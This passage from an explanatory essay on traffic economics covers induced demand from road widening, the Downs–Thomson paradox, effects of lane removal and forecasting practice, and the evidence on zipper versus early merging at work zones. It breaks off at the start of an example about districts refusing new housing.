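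All these studies measure the amount of driving rather than its speed, because records of speeds across many cities and decades do not exist. Two studies that did measure speed, both cited in Garcia-López and colleagues' British paper, reached different results. Kim found that repairing roads in California made traffic faster for about a year. Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik found that traffic grew strongly after highways were widened in the Netherlands, but the time drivers saved was still worth 40 per cent of the projects' cost. Extra traffic therefore does not always cancel the whole gain from a faster road, although 40 per cent is a poor return unless the roads had other benefits.

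The British paper concludes that more traffic did not bring more congestion. It found that 1 per cent more highway capacity brought 1.84 per cent more traffic, but only 0.72 per cent more residents and 0.70 per cent more jobs. It argues that a road can end up slower than before only if the people and jobs it attracts grow faster than its capacity. This conclusion comes from a model rather than measured speeds, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's own traffic figure. If traffic on a given set of lanes grows almost twice as fast as capacity, the standard formula implies slower trips. Some of the extra highway traffic may have come off smaller roads, which would help explain the discrepancy, but the study measures only highways.

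### The Katy Freeway

The best-known widened road is the Katy Freeway, the part of Interstate 10 that runs west from Houston. Texas widened it between 2003 and 2008 for about $2.8 billion, and it now has 26 lanes at its broadest. Only twelve of these are ordinary freeway lanes. The rest are managed lanes, which solo drivers pay to use, and frontage roads that serve the buildings alongside.

In 2015 the American Highway Users Alliance, which lobbies for road building, presented the project as a success. Joe Cortright, an economist who runs the website City Observatory, replied with travel times from Houston's traffic control centre. He wrote that the morning rush-hour trip took 30 per cent longer in 2014 than in 2011, and the evening trip 55 per cent longer.

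These figures do not prove that the widening made traffic worse, though people often quote them as proof. They start three years after the work finished, so they do not include trips on the old road. Houston was also booming in those years, and many of the new drivers would have come anyway. Defenders of the project add that the freeway carries far more people than it used to. Still, if the road was much slower in 2014 than in 2011, much of the rush-hour time savings lasted only a few years, whatever the cause. Finding out how much traffic the widening itself induced would require comparing the freeway with similar roads that Texas did not widen.

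### Can a road fill up completely?

In 2024 the economist Alex Anas argued that an elasticity of 1 is impossible in theory. His lecture *Downs's Law Revisited* (Anas, 2025) sets out the reasoning. People drive more after a widening because the trip is quicker. If the road filled up until the trip was as slow as before, the extra drivers would have no reason to be there.

A little algebra makes this exact. Suppose capacity grows by 1 per cent and traffic by g per cent, so the ratio of traffic to capacity falls by 1 − g per cent. Let each 1 per cent fall in that ratio shorten the trip by s per cent, and let each 1 per cent cut in trip time attract e per cent more traffic. Then

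g = e × s × (1 − g), which gives g = es/(1 + es).

This is below 1 for any finite values of e and s. In one example with e = 0.5, Anas finds that a 1 per cent widening brings 0.66 per cent more traffic and shortens the trip by 1.35 per cent. With e = 0.1, traffic grows by only 0.29 per cent. He cites estimates of e between 0.4 and 0.8 for Boston and Louisville, and much lower ones elsewhere. On the road that goes from 4,000 to 6,000 vehicles an hour, e = 0.5 would mean 17 per cent more traffic and a trip of about 26 minutes, so drivers would keep most of the gain.

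Anas applies the same reasoning to people who move house. If a faster road draws residents to a suburb, land there becomes more expensive and the larger workforce lowers wages. Both changes deter newcomers before commutes become as long as they were. He thinks widened roads jam again mostly because the city has grown. He also points out that Downs himself observed in 1962 that new capacity reduces congestion on the expressway and on competing streets.

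He also criticises how Duranton and Turner measured congestion. Kilometres driven measure how much people use the roads, not how long they are delayed, and lane kilometres measure the size of a network, not how much traffic it can take at the places where queues form. If a city extends its highway into open country, both driving and lane kilometres may rise by 10 per cent while the queue downtown shrinks, grows or stays the same.

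Amedi accepts Anas's argument for people who already own cars, but adds the choice of whether to own one, which Anas leaves out. A car costs its owner a large sum each year even if it is never driven. Suppose that many households without a car would find one just worth the money if the trip took 35 minutes. When the widening cuts the trip to 23 minutes, they buy cars until it takes 35 minutes again. Traffic has then grown as much as capacity, so the elasticity is exactly 1. Existing owners drive no more than before, because the trip is no quicker. This matches the Israeli records, in which most of the extra driving came from extra cars. Once nearly every household that might want a car has one, Anas's argument applies again. Amedi suggests that widenings in the United States may therefore relieve congestion better now than when Duranton and Turner's data began, since there were 913 vehicles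 per 1,000 Americans in 2023, compared with 658 in 1983. Nobody has yet repeated their study with recent data to check this.

An elasticity of exactly 1 depends on many households being willing to buy a car at the same travel time. If one would buy at 34 minutes, another at 30 and another at 25, the road would have to stay somewhat faster to keep the new owners, and the elasticity would be below 1. Car ownership can therefore bring the elasticity close to 1, but doesn't guarantee that it equals 1.

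Car ownership alone cannot explain a figure above 1 either, though Amedi suggests that it might when households have different incomes. If the trip ended up slower than before the widening, a car would be worth less, and fewer households would want one. Something else has to change for a road to end up slower, such as the quality of the alternatives to driving. Amedi notes that new roads can make public transport less attractive, which matters most in city centres, where the Israeli estimates are highest.

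### Who gains when the road fills up

The new drivers are better off, or they would not have come, but they also delay everybody else. Goodwin stresses both points. The widened road with 25 per cent more traffic shows how economists weigh the new drivers' gain against the delay.

If traffic had stayed at 6,000 vehicles, each driver would have saved 12.2 minutes, for a total of 1,219 hours. The 1,500 newcomers lengthen the trip from 23 minutes to 27.3, so the original drivers lose 432 of those hours. The newcomers gain less than that. One who was almost willing to drive when the trip took 35 minutes gains nearly the full 7.9 minutes now saved, while one who only just decided to drive after the change gains almost nothing. On average they gain about half of 7.9 minutes, or 98 hours for all 1,500. Transport economists call this the rule of a half. The 1994 committee found that the delay newcomers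 cause is usually much larger than their gain.

Even so, the widening in this example leaves every driver better off. The original drivers still save 787 hours and the newcomers gain 98, for a total of almost three-quarters of what would have been saved if traffic had not grown. The people who pay for the lanes may lose, as may those who live beside the road and breathe the exhaust of 1,500 more cars.

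If traffic grows by 50 per cent and the trip goes back to 35 minutes, the original drivers gain nothing. Whether the newcomers gain depends on why they came. If they are all people who were almost willing to drive when the trip took 35 minutes, they gain nothing either. The economist John Dodgson told the committee in 1994 that a road which fills up at once in this way has no benefit. Goodwin, who signed the committee's report, now thinks this case is unrealistic, because thousands of travellers would all have to stay at home if the trip were slightly longer and drive if it were slightly shorter. But if the traffic grew because the city did, the newcomers may gain a great deal from their trips, and the road now carries 3,000 more people at the old speed.

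When a widened road fills up again, drivers usually lose only the time the widening had saved them. The trip takes as long with 9,000 people on the road as it did with 6,000 before, so nobody's trip has become longer. Their behaviour still looks like a social dilemma because they could do better. Once there are 7,500 vehicles on the widened road, each one adds a total of about 29 minutes to the others' trips. An average newcomer, who gains about 4 minutes, should stay away if she values a stranger's minute at more than about a seventh of her own.

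It would be strange to blame only the newcomers, though, because a driver who has used the road for twenty years adds the same 29 minutes as one who started last week. The long-standing driver may need the trip more, but getting there first gives him no better claim to the road. Many of Amedi's newcomers are parents of small children who have bought a second car, and most people would not call that selfish. If all the newcomers stayed away, the original drivers would gain 432 hours and the newcomers would lose 98, so it would be a Pareto improvement only if the original drivers paid the newcomers. Like the drivers behind the mattress on the Cape Cod road, they have no way to arrange the payment.

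### When everyone ends up slower

A widening can make every trip longer if the new drivers come from a railway that then gets worse. Unlike an extra driver, an extra train passenger often helps the others, because more fares pay for more frequent trains and everyone waits less. When passengers leave, the operator runs fewer trains or raises fares, so more passengers leave and the road they move to gets slower. In 1987 the British researcher Martin Mogridge and his colleagues named this the Downs–Thomson paradox, after Downs and the British transport economist Michael Thomson.

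Suppose 10,000 people travel to work by road or rail. The road takes 10 minutes plus 8 minutes for every 1,000 cars on it. The train, including the wait, takes 60 minutes minus 4 minutes for every 1,000 passengers. People choose whichever is quicker, so they settle at 2,500 drivers and 7,500 passengers, where both trips take 30 minutes. The city then widens the road, so that every 1,000 cars add only 6 minutes.

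| Drivers | Passengers | Trip by widened road | Trip by train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 25 min | 30 min |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 28 min | 32 min |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 34 min | 36 min |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 min | 40 min |

The first passenger to switch saves 5 minutes. He adds a total of 15 minutes to other drivers' trips and, by weakening the train service, a total of 30 minutes to the remaining passengers' trips. Others switch for the same reason until road and rail both take 40 minutes. Adding a third to the road's capacity has made the trip 10 minutes longer for all 10,000 people. Returning to 30 minutes would be a Pareto improvement, but no one can bring it about alone, because a driver who goes back to the train still has a 40-minute trip.

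The damage depends on how the train operator responds. If the city paid to keep the trains as frequent as before, the train would still take 30 minutes. People would switch to the widened road until driving took 30 minutes too, with about 3,300 drivers on the road. The city would have paid for lanes that left everyone's travel time unchanged, as happens when it widens the narrow road in Pigou's pair while some drivers still take the other. The paradox also requires that people can easily switch between driving and the train, and that the train service improves with more passengers. On a line so crowded that some people cannot board, losing passengers improves the service.

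Dechenaux, Mago and Razzolini tested the paradox in the laboratory in *Traffic congestion: an experimental study of the Downs-Thomson paradox* (2014). Players repeatedly chose between a road, where the cost to each user rose as more people joined, and a metro, where it fell. The experimenters varied the road's capacity, the number of commuters and the way the metro set its fares. The total number of players on each route came close to the equilibrium, and in such a game this behaviour makes a larger road harmful. Individual players' habits differed, and some of these differences persisted to the end. Some versions of the game had two equilibria, and larger groups found it harder to coordinate on one of them. As with the Braess experiments, the results do not show how many real roads and railways have costs that change in this way.

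There is little evidence from cities. Duranton and Turner found that the supply of public transport had no detectable effect on driving in American cities, where few people use it, so the paradox can have little effect there. In Europe, where public transport carries many more people, Garcia-López and colleagues found that congestion fell when cities expanded their railways, which suggests that enough people switch between road and rail to affect congestion. To confirm the paradox itself, researchers would also have to show that a railway cut its service because it lost passengers to a road, and that trips by both then became slower.

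### When a city takes lanes away

If extra lanes attract drivers, removing lanes should put some off. Sally Cairns, Goodwin and others collected around a hundred cases in which a city gave road space to buses or pedestrians, or lost it through maintenance work or a disaster. The results varied widely, and larger changes had larger effects, but traffic often fell enough to prevent the predicted chaos. Goodwin compares the pattern to induced traffic in reverse. Car trips into central Seoul also fell after the city demolished its expressway.

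The formula shows why it is easy to predict chaos when a road loses capacity. Suppose the road with 7,500 vehicles goes back from a capacity of 6,000 to 4,000. If all 7,500 drivers kept coming, the trip would take 57 minutes. If the 1,500 who came because of the widening stopped driving, it would take 35 minutes, the same as before the widening. In that case, a forecast that assumed nobody would change their habits would overestimate the trip time by 22 minutes.

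Drivers need time to adjust, however, and until they do, some crowd the neighbouring streets. Researchers at the University of Westminster studied five low traffic neighbourhoods in London, areas where the council blocks through traffic on residential streets. Traffic and journey times on the surrounding main roads rose in the first year, but average journey times had largely returned to their earlier level by the second and third years. The researchers suggest that drivers had found other routes, switched to other transport or given up some trips.

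When a city removes lanes, people also lose trips. Some were worth little to those who made them, but others mattered to people who had no good alternative. Judging a lane removal only by how much traffic disappears is a mistake, as is judging a new road only by how much traffic it attracts, because neither figure measures whether the trips were worth making.

### What forecasters do now

Britain's Ministry of Transport advised in 1968 that large road schemes often brought 5 to 25 per cent more traffic than the normal forecast. In the late 1970s it decided to ignore this induced traffic in nearly all cases, for reasons Goodwin has not been able to trace. The 1994 committee reversed that decision, and planners now usually use models in which the amount of car travel depends on how long trips take.

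Ignoring the response overstates the benefit of a new road in two ways. Suppose planners expect traffic on the old road, which has a capacity of 4,000, to grow from 6,000 to 9,000 vehicles whether or not they widen it. The formula then gives a trip of 97 minutes without the widening and 35 with it, a saving of 62 minutes. But long before the trip took 97 minutes, many people would have changed their hours, jobs or means of transport, so much of the saving is relief from a jam that would never have happened. If the widening then attracts extra traffic, the trip on the new road will also be slower than forecast. The department's appraisal manual used to warn that a model with traffic far above capacity "breaks the bounds of common sense". The current guidance asks modellers only to review the formula if a significant proportion of roads are over capacity, without defining "significant".

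Checking forecasts against actual traffic has been no simpler. From 2002 National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads, looked for induced traffic by comparing traffic on its new roads with its forecasts. But the national forecasts were too high throughout that period. If traffic on a widened road grew by 15 per cent when the forecast was 20 per cent, the widening would seem to have induced no traffic, even if traffic on similar roads nearby had grown by only 5 per cent. In 2017 researchers working for a countryside charity compared the new roads with similar roads nearby instead, and found about as much induced traffic as the 1994 committee had reported, or more.

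National Highways adopted that kind of comparison in 2024. One of the first reports to use it covers two stretches of the M1 motorway where the company had opened the hard shoulder to traffic. The company's planners had expected both to offer high value for money, but the report rated one low and the other medium, mainly because journeys had not become quicker. The data end in 2022, so the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much induced traffic was to blame. Goodwin wants the company to apply the new method to all the roughly one hundred schemes it has evaluated since 2002, which he thinks would produce the most important evidence on the subject in a generation.

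Lorries and vans remain an exception. The department's guidance generally assumes that total freight traffic is fixed, so a new road can change a lorry's route but not the number of lorries. Goodwin calls this untenable. A 2014 review for the department found that a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices cuts the distance lorries drive by 2.5 to 4 per cent, and a firm that responds to the cost of fuel should also respond to the cost of a driver's time. In 2025 the department proposed more than tripling the value it puts on an hour saved by a heavy lorry. One reason its consultants gave is that firms can make more journeys when each one is quicker.

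## Merging where a lane ends

A widened highway fills up again because quicker trips attract more drivers. Where roadworks close a lane, the drivers are already there and compete over who goes first.

In an early merge, drivers leave the closing lane as soon as a sign announces the closure. In a zipper merge, also called a late merge, they use both lanes up to the closure and then take turns entering the open lane, like the teeth of a zip. Most American drivers merge early, and those waiting in the open lane tend to regard anyone who passes them in the closing lane as a cheat, as Tom Vanderbilt once did.

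Learner drivers in Minnesota are taught to move over when they see the first warning sign, so they think anyone who doesn't is in the wrong, according to *Late Merge … the Zipper System*, an October 2008 note from the state's transport department (MnDOT). But Minnesota law lets a driver stay in either lane until the sign that orders a merge, and the earlier signs only warn of what is ahead. Ordinary signs may add to the misunderstanding. Safe Home Alabama's *Evaluation of Lane Reduction and Late Merge Signing* suggests that they give drivers the impression that only one lane has a duty to merge, which makes a late merger look like someone "cutting the line".

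Some drivers try to stop others from merging late. McCoy and Pesti, in *Dynamic Late Merge Control Concept for Work Zones on Rural Interstate Highways*, describe people who straddle the line between the lanes, or drive slowly beside another vehicle, so that nobody can pass. Pennsylvania was the first state to try the zipper merge at roadworks. According to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Late Merge Work Zone Traffic Control Strategy*, the aim was to reduce road rage between early and late mergers.

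### A queue of 300 vehicles

Suppose 300 vehicles are waiting at a closure that lets 1,500 through in an hour. Each takes up 40 feet, including the gap in front of it. If they all wait in one lane, the queue is 2.3 miles long. If they fill both lanes, it is 1.1 miles long. Either way the last vehicle gets through after 12 minutes, because the closure lets vehicles through at the same rate. The shorter queue moves more slowly, averaging about 6 miles an hour instead of 11.

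Suppose that 300 vehicles are waiting in the open lane and one more driver arrives. If she joins the back of the queue, she waits 12 minutes. If she drives up the empty lane and somebody lets her in at the front, she hardly waits at all. Everyone she has passed gets through one place later, which delays each of them by 2.4 seconds, or 12 minutes in total. Her late merge therefore shifts the delay onto other drivers without adding to the total. The 2007 blog post *More on selfish merge and jams* gives a similar example, in which a driver saves 500 seconds by delaying 100 others by 5 seconds each.

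Her advantage shrinks as other drivers do the same. In the table, 300 vehicles are already waiting, drivers at the closure take turns one for one, and nobody arrives after her.

| Vehicles already in the closing lane | Queue in the open lane | Her wait in the closing lane | Time saved by using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 miles | 0 min | 12 min |
| 50 | 1.9 miles | 4 min | 8 min |
| 100 | 1.5 miles | 8 min | 4 min |
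| 150 | 1.1 miles | 12 min | 0 min |

In each row, she saves as much time as the people she passes lose in total. When both lanes are full, she has nobody to pass.

Concern for other people's time is a weak argument against merging late. A driver who merges late gains exactly as much time as the others lose, so she should hold back only if she values their minutes as highly as her own, whereas a driver on Braess's link should leave it if she values a stranger's minute at more than an eighth of her own. The drivers she passes object because she has taken their places. They arrived first, and most people think whoever arrives first should go first, even if the total waiting time would be the same in any order.

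The argument against her is stronger if she slows the whole line. If a car has to brake sharply to let her in, and this delays each of the 300 drivers behind by one more second, they lose another 5 minutes in total. Other people then lose 17 minutes so that she can save 12, and she should hold back if she values a stranger's minute at more than about 70 per cent of her own.

### Who is the defector?

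Yamauchi, Tanimoto and colleagues (2009) simulated a road where two lanes become one and concluded that late mergers were playing a many-player prisoner's dilemma with the other drivers. *Dilemma game structure hidden in traffic flow at a bottleneck* (Nakata, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2010) developed the idea. In this kind of model, the road is a row of cells that each hold one car, and cars move forward by simple rules that include some random braking. Cooperators always drive in the lane that continues. Defectors drive in whichever lane is less crowded and push into the continuing lane just before the closure. In dense traffic, the defectors made the jam worse and fewer cars got through. The researchers proposed that drivers in the continuing lane should firmly refuse to let defectors in.

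The result depends on traffic density. *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues, 2014), by members of the group, summarises the two earlier studies and reports that the dilemma appeared at high density but not when traffic flowed freely or had already jammed. The paper also simulates a two-lane road with no closure, on which defectors changed lanes to get ahead. There the dilemma appeared only at some middle densities. Once the road had jammed, a driver who moved into a gap in the other lane helped both herself and the traffic as a whole.

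Dense traffic that is still moving well is dangerous because a small disturbance can turn it into a jam. Physicists call this state metastable. *More on selfish merge and jams* gives rough figures. A closure might let through 1,500 cars an hour if they merge while moving, but only 1,000 once they have to stop and start. If 1,100 cars arrive each hour and merge while moving, there is no queue. But if a few late mergers force others to stop, a queue grows by 100 cars an hour, and after an hour the last car waits 6 minutes. This is a real social dilemma, because each late merger gains a few places but helps cause an avoidable jam, and everybody would be better off if everybody merged early.

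Highway agencies usually consider a queue that has already formed, and they blame drivers who merge early for leaving road space unused. *Improving the Effectiveness of Zipper Merge Lane Control in Freeway Work Zones* (Savolainen, Gates, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the empty stretch of the closing lane as lost capacity. That can be misleading, because capacity usually means the number of vehicles a road can pass in an hour, which at a closure depends on the remaining lane. The empty stretch is mainly storage space for queued vehicles. The blog post *More on selfish merge and jams* similarly denies that there is any "extra pavement" for late mergers to use, since the number of cars that get through depends only on the narrowest point.

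Storage still matters to drivers who leave the road before the closure. Suppose the left lane closes and there is an exit 1.5 miles before the roadworks, so early mergers queue in the right lane, across the exit. With 300 vehicles in a single line, a driver heading for the exit has about 100 vehicles between her and it, and loses about 4 minutes. If the same vehicles filled both lanes, the queue would end before the exit and she would lose no time. Drivers going through the closure would wait exactly as long as before, so the change would be a Pareto improvement.

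A long queue can also surprise drivers approaching it. Nebraska's conventional signs stood about a mile before the closure. A single line of 2.3 miles would stretch well past them, and drivers would meet stationary cars before seeing any warning.

According to the simulations, drivers should refuse to let late mergers in, while the highway agencies want drivers to take turns with them. Much of the disagreement disappears once the state of the traffic is specified. Early merging helps keep traffic flowing before it breaks down, and zipper merging organises a queue that has already formed. MnDOT accordingly tells drivers to merge as soon as it is safe in light traffic and to stay in their lane when traffic is heavy and slow. Between these conditions the choice is harder, because drivers cannot tell how close the traffic is to breaking down.

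### Two conventions

Once there is a queue, late merging isn't a prisoner's dilemma if only travel time matters and vehicles pass the closure at the same rate wherever they merge. If every driver selfishly chose the shorter lane, both lanes would fill, producing a zipper merge without any signs, and everyone would wait as long as if they had all merged early.

Many closing lanes nevertheless stay nearly empty, because merging late is unpleasant. The driver may feel guilty, another driver may block her, and she may have to force her way in at the front. Suppose that all this is as bad for her as 15 extra minutes of waiting if she is the only late merger, but only as bad as 2 extra minutes if 100 others are in the closing lane with her. She would save 12 minutes by merging late alone, which is less than 15, so she merges early. With the 100 others she would save 4 minutes, which is more than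 2, so she stays in the closing lane.

If most drivers are like her, both conventions can last. Where everyone merges early, a lone late merger regrets it, and where both lanes are full, a driver who moves over early gains nothing. This is a coordination game when a queue has already formed, about as many vehicles get through the closure under either convention, and a driver dislikes being the exception more than she values the time saved. The third condition is easiest to meet in short queues. With 50 vehicles at the same closure, a late merger saves at most 2 minutes, which may not be worth an angry look. With 600, she could save 24 minutes, and more people will be tempted to merge late.

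Early merging also requires more restraint from drivers than the zipper merge, because it works only if each driver stays out of an empty lane that would save her time. In a zipper merge, once both lanes are full, there is no empty lane to resist, and drivers need only take turns at the end. The zipper merge is therefore easier to keep up, although it is harder to start.

A driver who tries to start a zipper merge alone may make things worse. The blogger who had criticised selfish merging in 2007 changed his mind about the zipper merge the next year. In *Solving Selfish Merge, again*, he estimates that 1,200 to 1,400 cars an hour would get through if drivers filled both lanes and took turns, compared with 1,100 to 1,200 if they crawled along in one lane with a few merging late. At the midpoints of these ranges, 300 cars would take about 14 minutes with two full lanes and 16 with one. These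 are guesses, and he says more research is needed. If they are right, late merging does harm until about half the drivers do it. He thinks people dislike it mainly because it feels like cheating, and that it would stop feeling that way if everybody did it. As with Schelling's neighbours and their lamps, the problem is how to get enough people to change at once.

### Does the zipper merge save time?

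People who recommend the zipper merge often say that it cuts delays by 40 per cent. The figure seems to come from Minnesota, where it described the reduction in queue length. According to MnDOT's 2008 note, the zipper merge shortened queues by up to 50 per cent, and 40 per cent was common. The department also measured travel times through the roadworks and found that the zipper merge had no effect on them.

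The 300-vehicle queue shows why both findings can be true. Spreading the vehicles evenly over two lanes halves the length of the queue, and putting 40 per cent of them in the closing lane shortens it by 40 per cent. Neither arrangement changes how many vehicles get through each minute. Later accounts have blurred this distinction. Savolainen and colleagues, for example, cite the Minnesota figure as a 40 per cent reduction in both congestion and queue length.

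The zipper merge could still save time if taking turns let more vehicles through the closure. Early evidence for this came from a 1999 University of Nebraska study that compared a conventional merge with Pennsylvania's late merge. According to *Evaluation of the Late Merge Work Zone Traffic Control Strategy* (Beacher, Fontaine and Garber, 2004), the late merge passed 1,730 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,460 for the conventional merge, and had 75 per cent fewer forced merges. But the Nebraska study had only four days of data and could not separate the effect of the merging method from other differences between the sites.

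Beacher and colleagues ran a trial in Tappahannock, Virginia, in the summer of 2003, on a road where roadworks had closed one of two lanes. They put up signs with instructions to stay in lane until the merge point and then take turns. The share of vehicles using the closing lane rose from 33.7 to 38.8 per cent. Throughput rose from 256 to 258 vehicles per quarter of an hour, but neither this change nor the change in queuing time was statistically significant. Many drivers did not take turns, and lorries in particular still straddled the lanes. The site was also a poor test because there were traffic lights and side roads within the queue, and drivers there were already used to merging early.

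The same researchers simulated closures with different numbers of lanes, assuming that almost all drivers took turns. The table shows the average number of vehicles that got through per hour over a range of traffic levels and shares of lorries.

| Lanes before and after | Conventional merge | Late merge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1,269 | 1,274 |
| 3 to 1 | 1,154 | 1,285 |
| 3 to 2 | 2,304 | 2,279 |

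Only the gain where three lanes became one was significant. For the other two layouts, the late merge did better when lorries made up about 20 per cent or more of the traffic. Lorries accelerate slowly and leave long gaps in front of them, which cars waiting in the other lane can fill. In Tappahannock only about 6 per cent of vehicles were lorries. The loss on the three-to-two layout seems to have come from cars in the middle lane, which moved left to avoid the merging traffic and slowed the left lane.

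Michigan had the most favourable result. In 2006 it tried message signs at several motorway sites. The signs told drivers where to merge when average speeds dropped below a set level, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Use either a late lane merge system or an early lane merge* (2013). *Applicability of Zipper Merge Versus Early Merge in Kentucky Work Zones* (Lammers, Pigman and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average delay over 10,000 feet of road was 68 seconds with the system and 181 without it, a difference of more than 60 per cent. But the trial's researchers had no measurements from before it began, so they compared westbound traffic on Interstate 94 with eastbound traffic under ordinary signs. The two directions may have carried different amounts of traffic at different times, and even a small difference can change delays a great deal when a road is near its limit.

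Lammers and colleagues then tested the zipper merge on a bridge on Interstate 275, between Kentucky and Indiana, by driving through the queue repeatedly at rush hour. Drivers merged early from August to mid-October 2015. From then until December, they were told to use the zipper merge. In the morning, the average time in the queue rose from 4.8 to 6.5 minutes, while the queue shortened from 0.57 to 0.49 miles. In the evening, the average time rose from 6.5 to 7.6 minutes and the queue lengthened from 0.76 to 0.86 miles. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the season had changed between the two periods. The researchers still recommended using the zipper merge on other projects, partly because of what they had seen at a second bridge, where they had no early merge to compare it with.

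Florida's results depended on the amount of traffic. Researchers there tried three systems for six days each at a closure where three lanes became two. Vaughan, Cline and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Zipper Merge for Work Zones* that signs telling drivers to merge early worked best when fewer than 1,500 vehicles an hour arrived in each lane, and signs telling them to merge late worked best between 1,500 and 2,000. There was too little data above 2,000. This fits the idea that early merging suits moving traffic and the zipper merge suits traffic that is queuing or about to queue. But Savolainen and colleagues' summary of the Florida work is less favourable to the zipper merge. In it, the early system raised capacity compared with ordinary signs, but the late system did not raise it significantly.

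*Dynamic Late Merge Control at Highway Work Zones*, a Maryland study by Kang, Chang and Paracha, found that a late merge system with electronic signs could let more vehicles through than conventional merging, but could also cause too many conflicts between drivers if the new signs did not fit with the old ones.

Together, these trials give no good reason to expect the zipper merge to shorten a driver's own trip by much, except perhaps where three lanes become one or there are many lorries. The evidence for shorter queues is better, and the effect is easy to explain without a trial.

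### Is it safer?

If the zipper merge saves little time, its main benefit may be fewer crashes. When one lane crawls and the other moves at full speed, a driver changing lanes faces a large difference in speed. Two full lanes move at about the same pace. Filling both lanes also shortens the queue, so it is less likely to reach back past the warning signs.

The most substantial study so far is a recent one by Vaughan and colleagues at North Carolina State University, which compared ten rural motorway closures that used a dynamic zipper merge with five that used conventional merging. In the dynamic system, sensors detect slow traffic and electronic signs then direct drivers to use both lanes. In light traffic the signs go back to ordinary merging. The researchers compared the crash rate during the roadworks with the rate on the same stretch in earlier years, leaving out collisions with animals.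 The rate was 2.58 times as high as before at the conventional closures and 1.43 times as high at the zipper closures. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 44 per cent fewer crashes with the zipper merge, with a margin of error from 29 to 57 per cent.

The researchers had to leave out a sixth conventional site, where the crash rate had risen more than elevenfold, because it was so unlike the others. Including it would have made the zipper merge look even better. A more serious limitation is that the state chose where to use each method. The zipper sites were mostly in the mountains and carried less traffic on average, while the conventional sites were on straighter roads in the flatter part of the state. The conventional sites also had only 210 days of roadworks, compared with nearly 3,600 for the zipper sites. Comparing each site with its own past removes lasting differences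 between the roads, but not differences in how they respond to a closure. A busier road may well become more dangerous when it loses a lane.

The study found smaller benefits for traffic flow. Among sites with similar amounts of traffic, trip times rose less and speeds fell somewhat less with the zipper merge than with conventional merging. There were too few crashes to tell whether the zipper merge made them less severe.

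Smaller studies have mixed results. The Kentucky bridge had 15 crashes in 11 weeks of early merging and 13 in about 8 weeks of the zipper merge, a slightly higher rate. Seven people were injured in the first period and three in the second. Most crashes during early merging were rear-end collisions, while the zipper merge had more sideswipes, as one would expect when more cars merge at a single point. The Michigan trial found no significant difference in crashes.

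### How a convention changes

A sign can change the convention by telling everyone at once that they may use both lanes. MnDOT tried this on Interstate 35 between Pine City and Hinckley, a rural stretch that was congested only at weekends. Ordinary signs without sensors told drivers to use both lanes during backups, and drivers recognised the queue and did so. The department thinks people were glad to be told that it was "allowed". The signs removed drivers' doubt about what others would think, without making anyone more considerate.

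Signs have had less effect elsewhere. In 2023 and 2024, Savolainen and colleagues filmed three lane closures in Michigan and measured traffic with radar at a fourth in Missouri. At the Michigan sites, they started with fixed signs for the zipper merge, then added an electronic sign nearly a mile before the closure that told drivers to use both lanes during backups. The share of vehicles in the closing lane rose by 2.3 to 3.9 percentage points near the closure and by 4 to 5 points farther back. A second electronic sign near the merge point, telling drivers to take turns, added very little. The researchers therefore recommend a single sign about a mile ahead, where drivers have not yet chosen a lane.

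The closing lane's share also rose with traffic, by about 0.6 percentage points for every extra 100 vehicles an hour. At the quietest site, with about 940 vehicles an hour, less than 15 per cent of vehicles used the closing lane. Traffic did not suffer, because there was room for everyone to merge early, so the low share there does not mean the signs failed.

The same study included a survey of drivers in nine American states. Only 25 per cent thought the zipper merge safer than early merging, and only 32 per cent thought it better at reducing congestion. Most preferred to merge early whichever signs they were shown, though they said they would merge closer to the closure if there were an electronic sign. People who knew the zipper merge well, or felt comfortable with it, had a higher opinion of it. Experience may have won them over, or people who already liked the idea may have taken the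 trouble to learn about it. The trials give considerable support to drivers who doubt that the zipper merge shortens travel time.

Drivers who have used the zipper merge do not always like it either. Beacher and colleagues describe a survey at a Pennsylvania work zone in which 60 per cent of car drivers thought the late merge signs worked, but 73 per cent of lorry drivers did not. The lorry drivers who had difficulty merging tended to blame cars that sped to the front of the closing lane. A lorry cannot easily use a small gap, so its driver suffers more from other people's late merging and benefits less.

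Publicity can prepare people for the change. According to *As States Fall in Line, Does Zipper Merge Still Push Drivers' Buttons*, an article on Cars.com, Kansas began promoting the zipper merge six months before its first project, on a bridge in the Kansas City area. Many drivers there already knew it from neighbouring Missouri, and the Kansas spokeswoman said good comments far outnumbered bad ones. Wisconsin requires publicity for every project that uses an electronic merging system. A campaign has to reach drivers who use the same roads, because a driver who knows the rule still needs the driver beside her to let her in.

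The layout of the road can also encourage drivers to follow the rule. At a closure in Louisiana, engineers narrowed both lanes into one in the middle, so that neither had priority and neither group of drivers could see the other as intruders. Traffic divided more evenly between the lanes, but no more vehicles got through. *Solving Selfish Merge, again* proposes traffic lights at the merge point that would let in the two lanes alternately whenever a queue formed. Like Schelling's traffic signal, they would settle whose turn it was without relying on courtesy.

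Laws can enforce either convention. Indiana chose early merging and put up signs with flashing lights that forbade passing near the queue. When sensors detected stationary traffic beside one sign, the next sign further back switched on, so the ban grew with the queue. In a Michigan trial of the same idea, aggressive manoeuvres in the peak hour fell from 73 to 33. Studies found different effects on the number of vehicles getting through, with one reporting a small gain, another a loss of 5 per cent and a third almost no change. Driving past the queue in the empty lane is illegal under such a ban but legal in Minnesota, where MnDOT reminds drivers that it is illegal to block someone doing so.

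Germany's road traffic regulations require the zipper merge, called the *Reißverschlussverfahren*, or zip procedure. Where a lane ends or is blocked, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in immediately before the narrowing, with vehicles from the two lanes alternating. The rule settles where to merge and whose turn it is, both of which American drivers dispute, and it places the duty on the drivers who would otherwise be tempted to close the gap. Drivers who stay in the closing lane to the end are entitled to be let in, and those who move over early have no good reason to feel cheated by them.

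## Housing that every district wants built elsewhere

Few cities have a rule that makes districts take turns accepting new homes, as German drivers must when lanes merge. A new block of flats lowers rents a little across the city, while the people next door get the noise, the traffic and the shade. Those neighbours, or the councillor they elect, can often stop it from being built.

Suppose a city has ten districts, and each decides whether to host one new housing block. Each block is worth 1 to every district, including its host, because it lowers rents across the city. The host also loses 3. The table shows a district's net gain or loss.

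| Other districts that build | If it refuses | If it builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
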